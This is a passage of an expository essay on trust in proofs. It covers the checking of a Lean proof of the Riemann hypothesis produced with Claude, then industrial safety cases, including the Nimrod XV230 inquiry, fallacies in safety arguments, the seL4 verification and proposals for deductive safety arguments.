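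Fetzer's point matters less for a theorem about numbers, because the theorem makes no claim about a machine. A computer fault could only mislead people about whether the formal proof is sound, and repeating the check on other computers can reduce that risk. When the conclusion is that a braking system will work, rerunning the proof checker cannot remove the doubt, because the real brakes may behave differently from the model in the proof.

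### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, which he had produced with Claude. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859. No ordinary paper accompanied it.

The hypothesis concerns how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and an estimate that goes back to Gauss gives about 78,627. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1 and extends in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Mathlib's version. With the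 conditions in a different order, it reads:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (¬ ∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula −2(k + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on, because k starts at 0. The zeta function has no natural value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the definition excludes that point. Alpöge's code contains four other theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are similar functions that describe how primes are spread among remainders, such as 1 and 3 when dividing by 4.

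*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the code, outlines the argument. Simplified, it runs:

1. Take certain weighted sums over the primes up to x and subtract their expected size. Show that what remains is never much larger than √x over long stretches, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far out.
2. Show that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would be incompatible with this bound, so there is no such zero.
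3. Apart from the negative even integers, zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line where the real part is 1/2. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods, and Lean has checked them separately, with the bound as an explicit assumption. The first step is the difficult one. Alpöge's note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a setting where one can use calculus to count how many times a function vanishes at a point. There is no equally convenient method for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude used a chain of transformations called theta lifts instead. Claude proposed that for a sum up to X the chain should have about √X links.

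Alpöge admits in a footnote that he is not an expert in the parts of the proof Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He warned that his own description of those parts, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", and relied on the Lean code to settle any doubt. According to the note, a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called this number a joke and said he had not wanted a "slop writeup" attached to the problem. He also agreed that the Lean code was full of garbage, but pointed out that it compiled.

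### One day of checking

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, started checking on the day of the announcement. By 22:05 UTC that evening he had these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | no errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | identical |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | all accepted |
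| nanoda, on the exported proof | accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche (newer version), on the exported proof | accepted in about 3 minutes |
| con-leche, comparing the five theorems with a separate challenge file | all five match |
| lean4lean, file by file | all accepted, five of them only after he raised a limit on computing steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean | declined, because they could not handle one type definition in the proof |
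| Lean's own kernel, on the exported proof | still running |
| comparator | still running, but the statements and axioms had passed |

The two programs that declined gave no verdict because they reached a kind of definition they did not support. They had not found a fault. The newer version of con-leche supports that kind of definition.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Their reasons correspond to Buzzard's four questions. The theorem's statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same export file. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the one stated in Mathlib. Lean's kernel had by then accepted the export, as had con-leche, con-ron and several checkers that outsiders had written in other programming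 languages. The communities left the explanation of the proof's ideas to later work.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check that finished the same day. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted everything.

Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic also had a financial interest in good news, since its shares began trading that week. A skeptic might therefore question the checks' independence. But Lean's official kernel is older than Claude, and both mathematicians published their logs and the means to repeat their work. Anyone with the exported file and a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche, which takes a few minutes on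 enough processors. Readers do not have to trust Alpöge to believe the result, whereas referees often read a proof less closely when its author is well known.

### What the 1979 arguments got right

Nobody had read the code when the communities announced their confidence in it. Reading its 17 million lines at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. The proof therefore fails Tymoczko's test, and the reaction was much closer to Teller's view that a computer is a new means of checking.

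People accepted a proof that nobody could read, but readability alone would not have been enough for acceptance either. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written a proof of the same generalized hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers who had used AI models to examine the draft told Vakil of problems in the argument the same day. People could read the draft but did not accept it. Masullo had called it incomplete and released it early because of Alpöge's announcement, writes Datta (2026) in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, so its gaps are no argument against informal proofs in general.

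This counts against the claim that an unstudied proof gives little reason for belief, at least in its original form. Social scrutiny still played a part, but people examined what the proof relied on rather than the proof itself. Experts had read Mathlib's definition. Users had found and repaired the kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof" four months earlier, and others had written new kernels to guard against further bugs. This work supports every theorem that Lean checks, whereas De Millo and his co-authors assumed that each verification would have to gain credibility separately.

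Their prediction that nobody would study such proofs was wrong in this case. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. One edition has about 76,000 lines and a more readable one has about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition with six kernels, which took five hours, and all six accepted it. Reading that edition at ten seconds a line would take less than a month, although the lines are dense and many contain commands whose detailed steps the reader does not see.

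The prediction may still be right about ordinary theorems. The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, and Mathlib's statement of it takes a few seconds to read. Torres notes that when Buzzard posted his four questions, nobody had yet run the corresponding tests on many of the results OpenAI had released a month earlier. If a theorem interests few people and depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, its statement may go unread along with its proof.

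Mathematicians also found this theorem easy to believe. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that they had assumed it was true for decades. If a Lean proof had shown that the hypothesis was false, people would probably have looked for bugs first, as they did with the supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Part of the confidence in the theorem therefore came from evidence unrelated to Lean.

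### Belief, certification and understanding

People who disagree about whether mathematicians should accept this proof often mean different things by acceptance:

- **Belief** that the theorem is true. Most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had proved it.
- **Certification** that a particular proof establishes the theorem. Kernels can provide this, as can a referee who checks every step. The referees of the Kepler proof believed the result but could not certify the whole argument.
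- **Understanding** of why the theorem is true, which includes being able to explain the proof, answer questions about it and use its methods elsewhere.

By the end of November 2026, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was believed and had been certified, but it was very little understood. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and said that nobody yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

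A week before Alpöge's announcement, Friedman described belief in a Lean verdict as an appeal to authority. He was writing about the third sense. In the Proofs and Prompts essay he says that he does not know a verified result to be true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He follows Descartes, who accepted nothing that he could still doubt. One of Friedman's examples, taken from the mathematician David Bessis, is that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a line that meets the circle in three points will fail and, in failing, see why the claim is true, an experience that a kernel's verdict does not provide.

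By this standard, though, mathematicians often rely on authority. Hales wondered whether to cite Almgren's theorem based on other people's reputations, and many authors used the classification of finite simple groups without reading its proof. A Lean certificate is better than "Simon says" because a doubter can repeat the check without the author's help, although doing so still would not give Friedman what he wants.

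William Thurston, a Fields medalist, made the best-known case for understanding in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the controversy over the four color theorem arose because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its truth. The essay also describes what happened after he proved a series of strong theorems in the 1970s about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, though Thurston thought it still had problems to solve. He partly blamed the way he had written up his results, which gave outsiders little help with the thinking behind them. In his later work he put more effort into teaching people how he thought.

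Terence Tao has a similar worry about AI. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as comparing such work to "strip-mining the landscape", which yields all the fruit at once and leaves the land barren. He said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the work. Jeremy Avigad's *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) also emphasizes understanding. Thurston's experience makes the worry credible, since a field can suffer even when all its new theorems are correct. But he was describing one subject in the 1970s, and the attention the Riemann proof attracted in its first week suggests that mathematicians may be less likely to abandon a famous problem.

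Hales puts reliability first. Voevodsky's false lemma is a good reason to agree with him, since the mathematicians who relied on it presumably thought they understood it. A wrong explanation can feel as illuminating as a correct one. Thurston's point is equally hard to dismiss, because a certificate doesn't show mathematicians what to try next. The two priorities conflict mainly when time is short, for example when a mathematician must choose between formalizing a paper and rewriting it for readers.

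Others go further and doubt that an unintelligible proof achieves anything. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the mathematician Eugenia Cheng does not regard the AI-generated proof as mathematics. She compares it to a helicopter that can fly to the top of Everest, which would be a fine achievement but not mountaineering. Her objection is to calling the activity mathematics, and it applies even if the proof is correct. Campante, discussing the Navier–Stokes problem in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, asks what use knowledge is if nobody understands it well enough to apply it.

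For the Riemann hypothesis, part of the answer is that people can apply a theorem without understanding its proof. Many results in number theory that assumed the generalized hypothesis now hold without that assumption. One of them improves the primality test that Easwaran used as an example of a non-transferable proof, in which a reader had to take the author's word that the twenty numbers were random. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a version of the test needs no randomness if the generalized hypothesis is true. Eric Bach later proved that it is then enough to try every number up to 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 100-digit n, that is about 106,000 trials. The author can now publish the result of every trial, and a reader can repeat them all. (A slower test that needs neither randomness nor the hypothesis has existed since 2002.) The unread proof thus lets readers check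 other proofs without trusting their authors, but it does not help anyone adapt Alpöge and Claude's method to a new problem.

### From the code to an explanation

Specialists immediately began working backward from the code. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so few people could follow all of it even if it were well written. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians working together could produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, perhaps under 1,000. A columnist says in Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* that Fields medalists are starting to understand the proof, but only mentions this in passing.

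Rubinstein's working guide gives a better idea of the progress. He wrote it with three AI systems and had expanded it to 265 pages by 22 November. It covers only the original hypothesis, which it derives from one main inequality and two estimates. The main inequality is an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide proves the two estimates from published theorems, but it reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright. As an informal proof, it would have thirteen large gaps. Unlike in the quasithin case, there is a formal proof that the main result holds, so a reader can study the outline without worrying that the theorem might be false.

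That reassurance does not extend to every sentence of a written explanation, which may depart from the code and contain a false step even though the theorem is true. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's announced Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof. Anyone who writes one now will have to show that it follows the formal argument or have it refereed like any other paper.

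Alpöge intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Until he does, he cannot take responsibility for each step and explain it when a reader asks, as Greiffenhagen's interviewees expected of an author. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. The kernels' check of each step covers part of that responsibility, but it doesn't explain why the chain of theta lifts should have √X links.

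### The Clay Institute's decision

By December, no journal had published a complete readable account, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its million-dollar prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but told BBC News that the prize rules predate AI.

The rules require general acceptance by mathematicians around the world, in addition to the publication and two-year wait that also applied to Perelman's proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) alone judges whether a solution has this acceptance, and it does not have to explain its decision. It also does not take direct submissions from authors. If a qualifying journal published the proof in January 2027, the earliest possible award would be in January 2029.

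"General acceptance" could mean belief, certification or understanding, the three things mathematicians have been arguing about. Perelman's proof had all three by the time the institute offered him the prize. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was believed and certified within two days. If mathematicians take longer than the two-year wait to understand it, the institute will have to decide whether belief and certification are enough.

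## What is a safety case, and where are its unstated steps?

In many industries, regulators receive a safety case when they must decide whether to allow an operation, such as production on an oil platform. A safety case is an argument about equipment and people rather than numbers, and regulators have less time to judge it than the Clay Mathematics Institute, which can wait years before deciding whether mathematicians have accepted a proof.

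Kelly (2003), a safety researcher at the University of York, describes how European regulators came to rely on such arguments. They used to check mainly that a company had followed detailed codes, but now they expect the company to argue, with evidence, that its system is acceptably safe. The best-known British example followed the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that offshore operators write safety cases in addition to following rules.

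AmSECT, an American medical society, reports that operators of nuclear plants, public transport and defense equipment must write safety cases in Britain, Norway, Australia and New Zealand. Britain extended the duty to high-rise housing in October 2023, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people. International standards also recommend safety cases for railway electronics and radioactive waste, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

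### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "the car's brakes are acceptably safe". The author divides this claim into narrower subclaims until evidence can support each one directly. The author should also state any assumptions and the context, which specifies what the claims are about.

Many authors draw this structure in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its elements. Suppose a carmaker uses GSN for a new braking system. Part of its diagram might contain these elements, with arrows from each claim to whatever supports it:

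| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (top claim) | rectangle | The brakes are acceptably safe in normal use |
| Context | box with rounded ends | A family car on British public roads |
| Strategy | parallelogram | Argue separately about each identified hazard |
| Goal (subclaim) | rectangle | The car can stop from 100 km/h within 45 meters |
| Assumption | oval marked A | Owners have the brakes serviced every year |
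| Solution (evidence) | circle | Report on 200 test stops, the longest 41 meters |

The diagram does not explain why the test report supports the subclaim. It omits what the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), called the warrant, the principle that entitles someone to move from an argument's grounds to its claim. Here the grounds are the 200 test stops, and the warrant is that those stops represent real use.

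GSN grew out of an attempt to apply Toulmin's scheme directly to industrial safety cases. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, reports that industrial users needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail. Researchers at York therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with methods for breaking software requirements into goals. In the resulting notation, an author can write a warrant in an oval marked J, for justification, but the standard does not require one for every arrow.

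In this example the warrant is false. A car that brakes as hard as its tires allow stops in about v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how well the tires grip the road. At 100 km/h, this comes to 39.3/μ meters. If the carmaker tested on a dry track with new tires, where μ was about 0.95, the formula gives 41 meters, as in the report. On a wet road μ might be only 0.5, and the car would need 79 meters, so the subclaim would be false even if the test report were accurate.

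A braking engineer would notice this gap at once, and could limit the subclaim to dry roads or add tests on wet ones. Other gaps are less obvious. Brakes can lose power as they heat up, so tests with a pause after each stop are weak evidence about a long mountain descent. The testers may have used a different version of the brake software from the one the company sells. According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, many safety cases treat the context as assumed knowledge and often leave the assumptions implicit.

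### Why a gap may have no complete filling

Someone who doubts that an even square has an even root can remove the doubt with a short calculation. The carmaker could make the braking argument deductive too, so that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, by adding the premise "On every road in the stated context, the car stops within 4 meters of its longest test distance." The longest test stop was 41 meters, so the limit of 45 meters follows by addition, and Lean could check that step.

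But the added premise covers every future stop, and nobody can derive it from axioms. More tests can support it, though each set needs its own warrant, for example that a sprinkled track is as slippery as a road in heavy rain. An engineer who keeps asking for reasons eventually has to judge that the evidence is good enough, whereas a mathematician eventually reaches axioms.

Even a true warrant would not make the conclusion certain. Suppose the 200 tests were a random sample of real stops, and the car passed them all. If the brakes failed in 1.5 percent of stops, the car would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 200 tests, since 0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So the tests cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of one in 67 stops. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million stops without a failure.

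Some steps in a safety case are deductive. If the car has exactly three braking hazards and the carmaker has controlled each of them, then all the braking hazards are controlled. The hard part is showing that there is no fourth hazard. The carmaker can search thoroughly and report that it found none, which is good evidence but not a proof.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina point out in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* that knowledge about systems is always imperfect, so nobody can be certain that a safety case's conclusion is true. Researchers have proposed assessing how strongly one should believe it instead. Imperfect knowledge also limits what an author can achieve by stating a missing step. Mathematicians often remove the doubt by writing out a step they had in mind. The doubt remains after the carmaker writes down that its tests represent real use, but readers can now see what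 they need to investigate.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry. Its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refueling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

The aircraft's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. In the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*,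 Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He believed that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

He traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people responsible for checking whether the aircraft was safe had therefore already assumed that it was, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

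Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but arguing from it also relies on the unstated warrant that future flights will resemble past ones. There were reasons to doubt this. The manufacturer had installed permanent refueling equipment only in about 1989. The aircraft were aging, and the air force had begun using them more heavily, including over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod.

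The safety case's own documents recorded some of its gaps. BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, number H73, had both labels. According to the Review, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. The ministry's team did not read the company's reports carefully, and later classified H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

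An open hazard is like a `sorry` in a Lean file, except that Lean displays a warning to anyone who compiles the file. People had to read the reports to see how the Nimrod's hazards were labelled.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he says they argued that equipment was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, and so tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies". But his inquiry began with a crash, so it cannot show how often safety cases fail.

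### Fallacies in published safety arguments

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues started from safety arguments rather than accidents. They found eight that were publicly available and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument independently, then agreed on which of their criticisms identified real fallacies.

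| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical distances between aircraft in Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste storage in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management across European airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The agreed totals count a fallacy once if both reviewers found it. The reviewers also decided that one of the three criticisms of the Swiss case was mistaken. That leaves 45 fallacies, but 15 of them are instances of the same inference in the first case. Counting that inference once reduces the total to 31, of which only five were found by both reviewers.

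In the first case, evidence was repeatedly irrelevant to the claim above it. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four premises under it were only that somebody had specified parts of the training, which does not show that the specifications were good.

In the third case, the argument covered each region of airspace but not what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a colleague in the next region. The whole system could therefore be unsafe even if every region followed its own rules. The Swiss case had fewer problems, but it described its treatment of uncertainty as pessimistic or conservative without giving evidence.

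These numbers cannot be used as a general error rate, because the sample was small, both European cases were preliminary, and the researchers judged the arguments rather than the safety of the systems. The reviewers were also not experts in air traffic control or geology, so they may have marked some steps that a specialist could easily supply, just as a mathematician reading outside their own field would find such gaps in a sound proof. But omitting handovers is still a flaw, because a specialist who knows that they happen still needs a reason to think they are safe.

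Greenwell and colleagues then listed 33 kinds of fallacy that can occur in safety arguments. "Unrepresentative sample" covers the carmaker's dry-road tests. "Oversimplification" means using evidence from a model without showing that the model matches the real system. They left out errors of formal logic, such as inferring P from Q and "if P, then Q", because a machine can check a purely deductive argument. Most of the fallacies they listed concern whether the evidence is relevant and sufficient.

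### Leveson's criticism and the replies

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson doubts that writing better arguments is the right remedy. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She thinks writing such an argument encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that the brakes are safe has a reason to look for successful tests and to stop looking once there are enough of them.

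In *Nancy's White Papers* she also criticizes the effort that goes into assuring a system's safety after its designers have finished. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* she describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. She gives the Nimrod as an example.

Defenders of safety cases accept part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety at York, consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. Hobbs goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. But Habli and colleagues reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025)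 also concedes that a safety case produced just as paperwork has little value, and concludes that engineers need better practice rather than new notations.

The most detailed reply to Leveson is Wilkinson's, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He helped develop the British offshore system and was the principal architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he is defending his own work. He argues that a competent regulator must counter confirmation bias by challenging the safety case rigorously. He calls the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed model and thinks Leveson relies on it too heavily. He also argues that detailed rules have the same weakness as safety cases, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

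When a professional body writes a standard, its members presumably discuss why the required evidence would make a system safe, but according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, they generally don't make that argument explicit or record it. Replacing safety cases with rules can therefore leave more of the argument unstated. Rules may still work better in practice if they force engineers to take precautions they would otherwise argue were unnecessary.

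Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about accident rates. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the British system started, so they cannot show whether safety improved when operators began writing safety cases.

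Major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for either side to prove its point from accident figures alone. Wilkinson's main positive evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards better, partly because some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. But the review covered perceived benefits, and companies may believe that an expensive exercise helped them when it did not.

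In the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one participant pointed out that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the argument for their safety had many flaws. A faulty safety case is still a reason for regulators to withhold permission until someone supplies a better one.

### Do the conditions for tolerating gaps hold?

Mathematicians can tolerate gaps in proofs because they have shared training, independent readers, authors who answer questions and later users who find errors. A mistake also usually does limited harm. Safety cases meet some of these conditions, but how well depends on the industry and the system.

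Readers of safety cases have more varied training than readers of proofs. Braking engineers will think of wet roads without being told, but a manager who has to approve the case may not. Greenwell's two reviewers each marked two uses of language in the first case as ambiguous or misleading, with no overlap. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base could have supplied much of the missing knowledge, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

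Shared knowledge also helps less when every system is different. Wilkinson contrasts American nuclear submarines, which come in only a few classes, with offshore platforms, which usually have unique designs even when they look alike. An engineer who uses experience of one platform to fill a gap in another's safety case may therefore be wrong.

Some safety cases do have independent readers, because the British and Australian offshore regulators employ specialists to challenge the cases. But Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues note in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that reviewing safety arguments is laborious and requires expensive expertise. An official reviewer may also check the wrong thing. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that audits had "tended to chase paper trails" instead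 of checking what was happening on the ground.

Even a careful reader cannot check a safety case the way a mathematician checks a proof. A reader who doubts the 41-meter test result has to trust the test team or repeat the tests. Most safety cases are therefore not transferable in Easwaran's sense, however much detail they contain.

Authors can often answer questions, and a regulator has more power than a journal to make them do so, because it can stop a company from operating. But somebody has to ask, and the Review found that QinetiQ asked no intelligent questions at the key handover meetings for the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave also criticized the routine use of outside consultants, some of whom had never visited or examined the type of equipment they were writing about. Such a consultant might be unable to answer a question about how people really use the equipment. Even a well-informed author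 may need months of testing to answer a question, whereas Wiles could answer most of Katz's questions by email.

A safety case concerns one system in one setting, so few people reuse it as mathematicians reuse a theorem. Haddon-Cave complained that many lie on shelves once they are complete. Errors come to light mainly when people use the system itself. If a popular car stopped badly in the rain, thousands of drivers would soon find out. The safety case for the Swiss waste store, however, covers at least the next ten million years. It has to assume that people who disturb the store will have roughly today's technology, and nobody now alive can learn from experience whether that is right.

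People can still improve a safety case by looking for the faulty step when something goes wrong in use. Greenwell and colleagues proposed doing this after every failure and using the fallacies they found to improve later arguments. The Nimrod's engineers had a chance to do this before anyone died, when a duct ruptured in 2004. Haddon-Cave wrote that the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

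Safety cases differ from mathematical proofs most in the consequences of a mistake. If the quasithin gap had hidden an unknown simple group, mathematicians would have had to withdraw or repair the theorems that depended on the classification. The Ministry of Defence could also correct the Nimrod safety case after the accident, but the crew of XV230 had already died.

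## Would a formal argument make a safety case more trustworthy?

Proof assistants can now check proofs that no person could read, so some researchers have suggested using similar software on safety cases. One proposal is to prove that a system's software meets a formal specification and cite the proof as evidence in an ordinary safety case. Another is to write the safety case's own argument in logic.

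### seL4: a proof used as evidence

A microkernel, the small core of an operating system, controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) describes a machine-checked proof about the seL4 microkernel, which has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof, written in Isabelle, shows that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows.

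The specification leaves some choices open. In the original version, for example, the scheduler, which decides what runs next, could pick any program that was ready to run. The C code follows a stricter rule based on priorities, and the proof shows that its choice is always permitted. But the proof could not show that an urgent program ever runs, because the specification did not require that. An engineer who needs this guarantee has to add it to the specification or argue for it separately.

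The team found 160 bugs when it proved that the C code matched a more detailed version of the design. Testing and other methods had caught only 16 of them. Most of the 160 came from typing errors, misreadings of the specification or changes that a programmer had not made everywhere they were needed, but many could have crashed the system or let an attacker in. An earlier stage led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification, and roughly half of all changes at that stage corrected mistakes in the design. The proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development, which is about the same effort as the Kepler project.

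In 2010 the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware were correct. Trustworthy Systems no longer has to assume the compiler is correct, because a tool now verifies its output, at least when the compiler optimizes the code only moderately. People have reviewed the handwritten assembly, the boot code and the code that manages the processor's caches by hand, but these parts could still contain faults.

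The seL4 project therefore still tests its code, partly to check the proof's assumptions. Its page on the proofs also quotes a study of C compilers, including CompCert, which has its own proof of correctness. The testers generated random programs and looked for any that a compiler translated wrongly. By early 2011 they had found such errors in every compiler they tried except the development version of CompCert, which they had tested using about six years of processor time. This is good evidence that a proof removes the kind of error it covers.

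A safety case can cite the seL4 proof for the claim that the C code meets its specification. The claim that an aircraft or a medical device is safe needs further support, including reasons to think that the specification describes the right behavior. In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), the safety researcher Graydon explained why the same kind of proof cannot provide this support. Comparing source code with a formal specification is a mathematical task because both are written in formal languages, but a claim about a real-world system does not start out in one.

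### Making every inference deductive

The computer scientist John Rushby proposed in 2010 that engineers put as much of a safety argument as possible into logic and let software check the reasoning. According to Graydon, Rushby hoped this would let expert reviewers concentrate on questions that need judgment. If the experts find a document adequate, they add "this document is good" as an axiom. They can also remove an assumption and see whether the proof still holds. Rushby later argued that every reasoning step should be deductive, so that all the doubt lies in the premises.

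Consider the argument "the tests passed, so the system is safe". It is not valid as it stands, because a system can pass its tests and still be dangerous. It becomes valid once the missing premise is written down, and Lean then accepts it:

```lean
theorem system_is_safe (TestsPassed Safe : Prop)
    (report : TestsPassed)
    (missing : TestsPassed → Safe) : Safe :=
  missing report
```

Here `report` stands for the evidence that the tests passed, and `missing` is the premise that if they passed, the system is safe. Lean would accept the same lines even if `Safe` meant something unrelated to safety, since it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

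The added premise is just as doubtful as the step it replaces. Suppose that 80 percent of systems that pass these tests are safe. For a system that has passed, the premise "if the tests passed, the system is safe" is true exactly when the system is safe, so the premise and the conclusion both have a probability of 80 percent. Graydon makes the same point about hazards. Replacing "we searched for hazards adequately" with "we found every hazard" makes the argument deductive, but this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

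Writing down an unstated premise at least gives reviewers something to question, as with the braking tests. Greenwell and colleagues reviewed a European air traffic argument that inferred the whole airspace was safe from the safety of each region. A proof checker would have rejected the argument until its author added the premise that the whole airspace is safe if every region is. An expert who read that premise might have remembered handovers between regions, although nothing would have forced them to.

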